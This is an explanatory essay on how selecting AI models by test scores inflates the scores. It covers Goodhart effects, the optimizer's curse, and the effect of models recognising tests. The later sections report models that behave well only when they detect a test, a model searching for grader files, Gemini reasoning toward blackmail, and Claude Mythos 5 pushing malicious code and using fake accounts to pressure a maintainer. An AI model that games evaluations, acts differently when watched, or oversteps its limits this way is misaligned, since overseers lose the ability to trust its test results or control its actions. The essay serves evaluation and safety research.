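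If an audit finds a warning sign, the developers try to quickly identify the rough cause. They can read reinforcement learning logs, search the training data, test a series of checkpoints to see when the behaviour appeared, and check their explanation with small experiments. In easy cases, the cause may be a badly designed reward for one kind of task or a batch of poorly labelled data. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could reduce the guesswork in this step.

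The developers then return to a checkpoint from before the problem arose, change the training and try again. How far back they go depends on the cause. A fault from the last stage of fine-tuning may set them back a few days, but if it came from an early stage, they may have to discard most of an expensive run.

Under the proposal, the developers repeat the loop until the audits find nothing more. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they should change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems out of reach. The calculation with the two base rates supports this response, because it shows that a late pass after many failures is very weak evidence. The developers continue monitoring after release, and if they see a serious warning sign, they go back to looking for causes.

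Anthropic reports that it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found the model cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed this by changing the usual fine-tuning. Auditing before the end of training can therefore catch a real fault in time to act on it, but cheating on code is easier to recognise than most faults in a model's values.

### How often the loop can run

Each time developers find a fault, adjust the training and try again, they select a little for models whose faults the tests miss. Anthropic thinks that with excellent versions of all the proposed methods, developers could plausibly repeat this thousands of times without meaningfully weakening the methods. With only two or three methods and some bad luck, the process could fail after a handful of attempts.

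Suppose every training attempt produces a misaligned model and each test independently misses 10% of them. Two tests together miss one model in 100, so the chance that at least one misaligned model passes both is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Six tests together miss one in a million, so the chance that one passes all six is only about 0.1% even after 1,000 attempts.

Six tests are much weaker if they share a blind spot. If 1% of misaligned models can escape all six for the same reason, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 attempts is again about 63%, and adding more tests of the same kind won't lower it. The variety of the tests therefore matters at least as much as their number. For example, tests that all depend on what a model writes could fail together if the model recognises that it is being tested.

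Anthropic suggests looking for shared blind spots by having researchers who know all the tests try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the tests need improving. If they fail, that is weaker evidence that the tests are adequate, because there are many other ways for a model to be misaligned. Anthropic also expects the approach to stop working for models far better than people at reasoning about AI safety, which might find ways around the tests that no human team would think of.

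### Why a diagnosis is more powerful than a rejection

In MacDermott's example, 82% of models fail, so a failure carries only about 0.3 bits. Developers learn from it that something is probably wrong with the model, but not what. If they trace the fault to one of 200 equally suspect training tasks, the diagnosis carries 7.6 bits. More importantly, they can use the diagnosis to change how the next model is made, for example by correcting a reward or writing better examples.

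Diagnosing a failure also lets people supply knowledge that the test doesn't contain. A test may show only that the model agrees with false claims. Someone reading the training data might see that graders had preferred polite agreement, and realise that the same preference would discourage the model from criticising a user's plans. Correcting for that preference could then improve both behaviours, even though no test had measured the second.

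However, developers who use the same knowledge also fit their next attempt to the test. They look for the cause of a particular test result, choose a correction they expect to remove that result, and run the test again to see if it worked. The correction will appear to succeed whether it makes the model honest or only teaches it to avoid the tested kind of lie. Since the developers stop when the warning signs disappear, they may stop in either case.

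Suppose a diagnosis gives the next model a 30% chance of being aligned, three times the base rate in MacDermott's example. If only 10% of misaligned models pass the test, a model that passes has a 79% chance of being aligned. If the correction partly hides the fault and half of misaligned models pass, that chance falls to 44%, below the 50% from discarding the model and drawing again. The two approaches give the same chance when 39% of misaligned models pass.

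Developers can't easily tell which of these cases they are in, because the correction may have made the tests that guided it unreliable. A more general correction is probably safer. For example, removing a reward for cheating takes away a reason to cheat, whereas adding examples in which the model declines to cheat on the tasks where it was caught may teach it little about other tasks.

Developers get better evidence about whether a correction worked if they hold back some tests while making it. Cundy and Gleave recommend this for training with lie detectors, and the same applies to repeated audits. If a model passes the tests that guided its correction but fails one that didn't, the correction probably hid the fault. The held-back test has to differ enough from the others to detect faults they miss. It works best the first time, and developers need a new one once they use its result to plan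 another correction.

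## How choosing by score makes the score misleading

A model's test score always depends partly on luck. The questions may happen to suit it, or the graders may be lenient. Across all candidates the luck roughly cancels out, but the candidate with the highest score has probably been luckier than most, so its score tends to overstate how good it is.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer picks the highest scorer of 16 candidates, the winning score will on average be 2.5 above a typical candidate's, and half of that lead will be luck. The variances of value and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman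 and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for the split, which is that a high score divides between value and error in proportion to their variances. If the errors had only a quarter of the variance of the true values, a fifth of the winner's lead would be luck.

The winning candidate's score tends to overstate its quality even if the test is fair to every candidate, with errors that average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, after studying how companies choose among projects by their estimated value. An executive who always picks the project with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even though no single estimate is biased. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three equally good options and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about two with 30.

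The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the disappointment falls to 0.54, and the executive picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are two apart, it falls to 0.21, and the executive picks the best option 92% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.) Developers usually choose among finalists that have passed several rounds of tests, so the finalists are probably close together, and luck may account for much of the winner's lead.

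### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The optimizer's curse is one of several ways Goodhart's law can operate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which often occur together.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happened to raise the score. This is the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

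In *extremal* Goodhart, a score that works for ordinary candidates stops working for extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a grader that learned to give longer answers higher scores because longer answers were better in its training data. Beyond some length, longer answers are no longer better, but the grader still scores them higher.

*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to act to raise the score instead of just choosing by it. If a teacher trains pupils in exam technique, their marks rise more than their knowledge does. Training a model on questions like those in a benchmark, or against a lie detector, can have the same effect.

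In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. A model that behaved well only because it recognised a test would be another case.

Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal kinds. The other two can still affect a release decision, because the training process that produced the candidates may already have adapted to the tests.

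### How the size of the choice limits the overstatement

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a general limit on the optimizer's curse. The average amount by which the winner's score overstates its value is at most

σ√(2I)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random error in each score, and I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, in nats. The candidates' true values are treated as fixed, so I measures how much the choice depends on the errors in this round of testing. If the same candidate would win every time the test was repeated, I is zero and the winner's score is right on average. If the candidates are equally good and the errors alone decide the winner, I is ln N.

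The proof compares the actual choice with one that ignores the scores and so would have no overstatement. For any positive number t, the overstatement is at most I/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2I)/σ, where it equals σ√(2I).

A choice among N candidates contains at most ln N nats of information, so the overstatement is at most σ√(2 ln N). The table compares this limit with E<sub>N</sub>, the actual overstatement when the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal. Both are in units of σ.

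| N | 2 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, √(2 ln N) | 1.18 | 2.35 | 3.03 | 3.72 |
| Actual overstatement | 0.56 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The small number of bits in a choice therefore also limits how closely selection can fit the errors in a test. Ten choices, each among 16 candidates and all based on the same test, contain at most 40 bits (27.7 nats), which limits the overstatement to 7.4σ. For a training run that received 320,000 bits from the same test, the limit would be about 670σ, which is too high to offer any protection.

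The real gain has a ceiling of the same form. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study choices based on pairwise comparisons. They prove that the expected gain in true value is at most

σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons people make, and p is the chance that any given option is available in the choice at hand. If every option is available, 100 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3 standard deviations, and 10,000 allow up to 4.5, which is little more than a third higher.

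Longer tests reduce the overstatement faster. If a score is an average over n independent questions, its error and Russo and Zou's limit are both proportional to 1/√n. On right-or-wrong questions, the winning score among 16 candidates overstates the winner's accuracy by at most 6.8 percentage points on average if the test has 300 questions, and by at most 1.2 points if it has 10,000.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

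Russo and Zou's limit concerns the gap between a candidate's score and its average score if the developer repeated the test many times. That average may be a poor measure of what people want.

Suppose testers' ratings reflect honesty and flattery equally, and the two vary independently among candidates. With enough testers, random error disappears, so σ and the limit both fall to zero. Yet if the developer picks the best of 16, the winner's lead of 2.5 still includes 1.25 from flattery and only 1.25 from honesty. New testers would also give it 2.5, because the score accurately measures honesty and flattery combined. This is worse than ordinary luck, which a retest would reveal by producing a lower score.

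### Errors with heavy tails

The limit also holds only if extreme errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Among normal draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are more than five above it. As *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains, a very high score is then most likely to combine a fairly good candidate with a fairly large error in its favor, because an enormous value of either is so improbable. If the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error.

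A developer might accept only candidates above some score and keep raising that threshold. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors in the scores are independent of true value and have heavy enough tails compared with those of the true values, the average true value of the accepted candidates eventually falls back to that of all candidates. Raising the threshold then selects only for large errors. If the tails of the errors are lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates rises without limit.

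A grading flaw could have this effect. Suppose 1% of candidates exploit one, and their gains in score are so large and variable that the candidate with the largest gain always wins. All other scores are exact. The table gives the winner's average true value, in standard deviations above a typical candidate.

| N | 4 | 16 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the flaw | 1.03 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
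| With the flaw | 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

With 16 candidates, the flaw does little harm, because 85% of the time no candidate exploits it. With 1,000, at least one candidate almost certainly does, and the developer would do about as well choosing at random. The winning score still rises as candidates are added, so the developer can't tell from the scores alone that anything is wrong.

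Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which score answers to predict what people would prefer. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model were close to normally distributed, and the researchers found no extreme scores even when they deliberately searched for high-scoring text. That is reassuring about those two reward models, but a single bug in a benchmark for finished models can add many points to a score.

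Selection is less exposed to heavy tails than training is. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average score through rare, hugely overrated answers while its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero. Picking the best of N can't do this, because it makes any outcome at most N times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that the winning score grows no faster than about (ln N)<sup>1/θ</sup>, where θ is 2 for a normal distribution and smaller for heavier tails. This bound doesn't cover the heaviest tails, and it limits the score rather than the loss of true value.

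In *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, "catastrophic" means only that selection achieves nothing. One reader objected that this is not very bad, since it leaves the developer where it started. The authors replied that a model no better aligned than its base model would be a bad outcome for a company, and that nothing worse is possible when the errors are independent. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, score and value are negatively correlated among the top scores. A developer choosing among candidates with extremely high scores would then do better to take a lower-scoring one.

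Several readers also doubted that errors would be independent of true value, and the authors agree that this is a strong assumption. Relaxing it can make selection work worse, even when the test becomes more accurate. In one of their examples, the test is noisy for candidates within one standard deviation of the average and exact for all the others. The highest scores then nearly always come from ordinary candidates with lucky errors, so even very strict selection gains at most one standard deviation of true value. If the test were equally noisy for everyone, the gain would have no limit.

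### Best-of-N curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how true value changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They had this model compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. They then had a language model write n answers to each prompt, picked the one that a small reward model scored highest, and scored that answer with the large reward model.

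The large model's score at first rose with n and then fell. It closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in true reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The researchers found this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

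Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the errors were normally distributed and independent, a higher score would always mean a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because hard selection favours unusual answers that the small reward model never learned to judge. They interpret random error as showing up in α, which is lower than the small model's own scores would suggest for the slope.

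According to the formula, true reward peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is twice that, or at four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 5 nats, reaching it would take about 400 candidates, and losing the entire gain would take more than a billion. Sixteen candidates would achieve 84% of the largest possible gain. A developer choosing among a handful of models would therefore run little risk of going past the peak, as long as its tests were no worse than these reward models. With a cruder test, true reward could peak much earlier.

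*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, when true reward is bounded, a curve of this kind can change direction at most once. So once adding candidates has begun to lower true value, adding more will not raise it again. However, finding the peak requires a measure of true value other than the score used to choose.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale to see how the peak depends on the amount of human judgement. A model with 70 billion weights stood in for people, and they chose among up to 8,192 answers. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward they could reach grew in proportion to √(ln M), as their theory predicted. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. Plain ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M). The pattern persisted when they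 added enough noise to reverse about a third of the comparisons.

They conclude that K should grow in line with ln(pM). Since K is roughly ln N, the number of candidates worth choosing among grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who trains ten times as many candidates without collecting more human judgements mostly gets more chances to choose a candidate because of errors in its score.

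### Inflated scores in practice

Chang and colleagues measured how much selection inflates the scores of real checkpoints by choosing a checkpoint using half of the questions and comparing its lead over the last checkpoint on each half. The lead was on average 1.29 percentage points larger on the half used to choose the checkpoint, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.59. They averaged over 200 random splits for each training run.

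Luck therefore accounted for 1.29 points of the apparent 1.33-point gain, or nearly all of it, compared with half in the example with equal variances. Real differences between the checkpoints must have been small compared with the errors in their scores. Still, 1.29 points is far below Russo and Zou's limit of 4.3 points for 11 candidates and 660 questions. Checkpoints from the same run tend to get the same questions right, so much of the luck is shared and doesn't affect which one scores highest.

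The gain was inflated even when the rule used agreement among checkpoints instead of an answer key. It was 0.31 points higher on the half used to choose than on the other half.

Luck can also affect public rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site calculates each model's score from the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the result they liked best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten active between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

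To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is unremarkable. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, and if that is a 95% interval, two identical copies will differ by 12 points on average. A company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the best score could expect to gain about 21 points from luck alone. Real differences between variants would add to this. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found that private testing could put a weaker family of models above a stronger one that had submitted a single model. Their paper's estimates of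 the gain are inconsistent, with about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten in another.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They also acknowledge that private testing has legitimate uses, since developers often end up with several versions with different strengths and need some way to choose. A clear lead on a leaderboard can easily settle that choice. The developer then releases the version that Arena voters liked best, even though its lead is partly due to luck.

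Private testing also gives companies more of the site's prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a far larger gain than anyone could get by choosing a lucky variant. The added data had little benefit on other tasks.

### Fresh questions and held-out tests

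The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new questions. The choice can't depend on errors that haven't happened yet, so I = 0 and the new score is right on average. In the example with 16 candidates, the winner's score would fall from 2.5 to about 1.25. The developer has to pay for new questions and, where no answer key exists, for people to judge the answers. It also has to accept a lower score shortly before a launch.

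The new score is unbiased only if the developer accepts it. If the winner does badly and the developer moves on to the runner-up, the fresh questions have become part of the selection, so a high score on them is again partly luck.

A developer who can't get more questions can hold some back from the start, but then the choice gets worse. If the developer in the example uses half of the questions to choose and the other half to measure the winner, the error variance in the choice doubles and the real gain falls from 1.25 to 1.02. In Chang and colleagues' commonsense runs, checkpoints chosen using 1,024 questions were 0.87 points more accurate on new questions than those chosen using 32.

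The two halves also have to be independent. Chang and colleagues' data included several variants of the same question, so they kept each question's variants together when they separated validation questions from training data. The same precaution matters in tests of values, where one scenario often appears in many wordings. If a candidate does well on a scenario by luck, it will probably do well on the paraphrases too, so its score on held-out questions that include them will also be inflated.

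### Limited queries and other corrections

Developers who reuse a held-out test can limit what they learn from it by seeing only whether each candidate passed, which gives them at most one bit per result. After ten such results on a test with 1,000 questions, a candidate's score can't overstate its true performance by more than 5.9 percentage points on average. Guaranteeing less than one point would take about 35,000 questions. These are worst cases, and developers who aren't trying to exploit the test will probably overfit much less. But a developer who sees only "fail" doesn't learn which behaviour to correct.

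Adding randomness is another way to make the choice depend less on the errors. Russo and Zou consider an analyst who picks at random from the best few results rather than always taking the top one. If the 16 candidates were equally good, picking from the top four would reduce the overstatement from 1.77 to 1.20. In the example with equal variances, however, it would also reduce the real gain from 1.25 to 0.85. Random selection makes little sense for a single release, where the developer can choose the best candidate and test it again. It is more useful when the same test must be reused over many rounds of development.

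Smith and Winkler's remedy, which needs no extra questions, is to use Bayes' theorem to move each estimate towards what was plausible before the test. When the true values and the test errors have equal variance, this halves the winner's lead. If some scores are more reliable than others, the correction can also change the winner. Suppose the candidates' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A candidate that scores 2.5 on a quick test with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.25, while one that scores 2.0 on a thorough test with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 1.6. However, it is hard to know how much the true values vary. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised this objection, which is serious for human values because they have no answer key.

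Outsiders can't make this correction unless they know how many candidates a developer tested. Singh and colleagues therefore propose that leaderboards publish every result permanently and limit how many private variants a company can test, for example to three at a time. With three identical copies, the expected gain from luck would be about 9 points instead of 21. Having to reveal unfinished models' results may discourage companies from testing early. A limit on simultaneous tests does little if a company can test three variants every week, so publishing every result is probably the more important proposal.

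None of these corrections helps when a test measures the wrong thing, because fixing that takes new judgements as well as new questions. Gao and colleagues considered collecting fresh human feedback at intervals during training and using it to build a new reward model each time. Under their assumptions, this reduces the harm from extremal Goodhart, because each new reward model learns from the unusual answers that the last one encouraged. It doesn't correct for ordinary luck, and people have to label more answers in every round. If the people who provide the labels like flattery, each new reward model will also learn to give it high scores. A developer would notice this only with a different kind of test, such as having the model assess work whose faults are already known.

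## When models can recognise the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass that test, and selection can favour such a model even if nobody trained it to do this. For example, suppose two candidates have the same values and would each mislead users in 20% of difficult conversations. The first never notices that it is being tested, but the second notices in half of the test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, so it misleads testers only 10% of the time. The developer keeps the second because it scores better, even though it will mislead users just as often as the first would have.

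A candidate that recognises tests can also beat one with better values. If a candidate would mislead users 20% of the time but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it misleads testers only 2% of the time, so it would beat a candidate that misleads everyone 5% of the time. Retesting the winner on new questions of the same kind corrects for luck, but it wouldn't fix this problem, because the winner would recognise those too.

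Selection can have this effect only if candidates differ in how readily they notice tests. Successive models at least differ in how often they mention being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5.

If the ability to recognise the test is rare, a single selection has a limited effect, because a small set of candidates probably won't include one that has it. But if a candidate with the ability is selected and the next generation starts from its weights, all the new candidates may inherit it, and selecting among them with the same test won't remove it.

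Training can spread the ability to recognise tests faster than selection does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of test awareness of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. During tests, some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted.

### What a pass means

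How strongly a pass indicates that a model is aligned depends on how many candidates can tell they are being tested. In MacDermott's example, 10% of candidates are aligned, and the test passes 90% of the aligned candidates and 10% of the misaligned ones. The table shows what happens if some of the misaligned candidates recognise the test and always pass it.

| Misaligned candidates that recognise the test | Misaligned candidates that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
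|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 28% | 26% |
| 50% | 55% | 15% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 9% |

If no candidate model can tell that it is being tested, a pass is as good evidence as it was in MacDermott's original example, and the developer only has to worry about the test's ordinary errors.

If some misaligned candidates can recognise the test, a pass is weaker evidence of alignment, and selection makes test recognition more common among the misaligned candidates that remain. When 20% of misaligned candidates recognise the test, those that do make up 71% of the misaligned candidates that pass. If the developer then releases a misaligned model, it will usually be one that behaves differently when it doesn't detect a test.

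If nearly all candidates can recognise the test, selection hardly favours that ability. But a pass then shows little more than that the model can identify what evaluators want and provides it during tests. In the table, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls slightly below the base rate, because aligned candidates still fail by mistake 10% of the time.

Apollo Research came close to this situation with Claude Opus 4.6. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but because the model very often wrote that it was in a test, Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further work.

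### A simulation of selection on test scores

Eicher simulated how selection by test score affects a population of models over many generations. Each model is a collection of *beliefs*, pieces of information that influence its behaviour. Every belief has a test signal, which is how much it improves the model's score, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but does harm, whether or not anything in the model intends to deceive. A habit of behaving well only during tests would be an example.

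A model's score is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate. Models with higher scores leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal, ρ. If beliefs follow a normal distribution, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

¼ − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This gives 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and none when ρ is 1.

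In the simplest version, 35% of the population's beliefs were deceptive after selection when ρ was 0, and none were when ρ was 1. The average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across the range of ρ, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told a population with no deceptive beliefs from one where a third of beliefs were deceptive. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but had little effect on the outcome.

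Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups. Beneficial and harmful beliefs had equally high signals and neutral ones had low signals, so selection could remove neutral beliefs but could not distinguish harmful beliefs from beneficial ones. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the harmful group, deceptive beliefs made up an average of 31.8% at the end.

Part of this rise comes from how Eicher counts. The 10% covers only the harmful group, whereas the 31.8% covers every belief that scores well and does harm, including some from the neutral group. If the other 90% were split evenly between beneficial and neutral beliefs, removing every neutral belief would raise the harmful group's share only to 18%.

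Eicher also tried several remedies. Replacing test questions with new ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs, with no other changes, lowered the population's average true value. When evaluators gradually got better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell, which a company might not accept.

Results were best when the tests changed, the evaluators improved, and mutation replaced some beliefs with random new ones in each generation. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and true value rose, while test scores stayed about the same. Mutation probably helped by giving the better evaluators more alternatives to choose from. When there was mutation but the tests didn't improve, stronger selection raised scores and slightly lowered true value. Eicher didn't try the measures in pairs, so it is unclear how much changing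 the tests contributed.

In this very simple simulation, beliefs are separate items whose effects add up, all evaluators are alike, and no model can tell that it is being tested. The results illustrate how harmful traits can spread without anyone training for them, but the percentages aren't estimates for language models.

### How often models recognise a test

In December 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Inconsistent data and unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal a test.

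In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It identified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from six kinds of test, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py".

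GPT-5.2 mentioned the tests much less while it was taking them. It reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 27% of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), 1.2% of tests for reward hacking, and none of the tests of ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A model may be hiding what it has recognised, or it may not think about the question until asked.

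Newer models themselves raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

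The 96% figure covers every case in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility, whether or not it then behaved differently. It also doesn't measure how well the model can tell tests from real use. If the model had the same suspicion in 96% of real conversations, the suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart, and a model that behaved well whenever it was suspicious would behave well nearly everywhere. GPT-5.2 can identify nearly all tests while misclassifying few real conversations, which is more worrying in this respect than a high rate of suspicion.

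### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning to see whether awareness of a test affected what they did. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements about being in a test and rarer when they added such statements, according to The Decoder. Training meant to reduce scheming had also made models' awareness of tests more explicit, so some of the apparent improvement from that training may have come from models recognising the tests.

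Later experiments found that recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in tests and in similar real situations, using long tasks where they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Stating the correct purpose had the opposite effect to stating a false one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

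Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that Google DeepMind researchers found something similar with Gemini. When the model recognised a scenario as artificial and took it for a puzzle or a hacking contest, it behaved less ethically. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was the intended solution.

A developer could therefore reject a well-behaved candidate that misunderstood the test, or accept a badly behaved one that recognised the test and behaved well only for its duration. If suspicion of being tested changes every candidate's score equally, it affects only how safe the winner looks, but if it changes some scores more than others, the developer may choose the wrong candidate.

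Anthropic has measured how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested appears to influence its choices. It used tools that read a model's internal activity to check transcripts from its automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of the test shaped the model's actions. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, nobody can use the 43% to correct the model's test results.

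Even close study of a single failure may not show whether later models have improved or are only better at recognising the test. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests of the same kind. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of the tests explains the improvement.

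To check whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, researchers can alter its internal activity to suppress that recognition and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) notes that testers did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do the same. The method requires researchers to find the internal activity that represents the recognition and alter it without changing much else.

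### Replaying real conversations

The main alternative is to make the test as close as possible to ordinary use. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, developers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next response, and another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour is a forecast of how common it will be after release, and developers can later check the forecast by grading real conversations the same way.

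GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. For this model, at least, the method comes close to the case in which no candidate can tell a test from real use. A later model might still notice that a different model wrote the earlier replies.

Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, predicted it in seven, about what chance would give.

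Predicting the exact rate is harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although it was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, and estimate that a perfect simulation of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. The method might also have caught the problem sooner, since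 an automated audit of simulated responses found it when they applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model with this behaviour.

Agents are harder to test this way because they edit files and use other software. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that developers want to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the software's responses. At first, a judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original run, the matching code, past responses from the same tools and read-only access to network services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on employees' coding sessions.

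Rare misbehaviour is difficult to measure with the number of conversations a developer can practically replay. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. More common faults can also be too rare to help in choosing between candidates. If one candidate misbehaves in 10 out of 100,000 responses and another in 8, the developer would need to replay about 1.8 million conversations with each for the difference to be twice its standard error. With far fewer, the result of the comparison would depend largely on chance.

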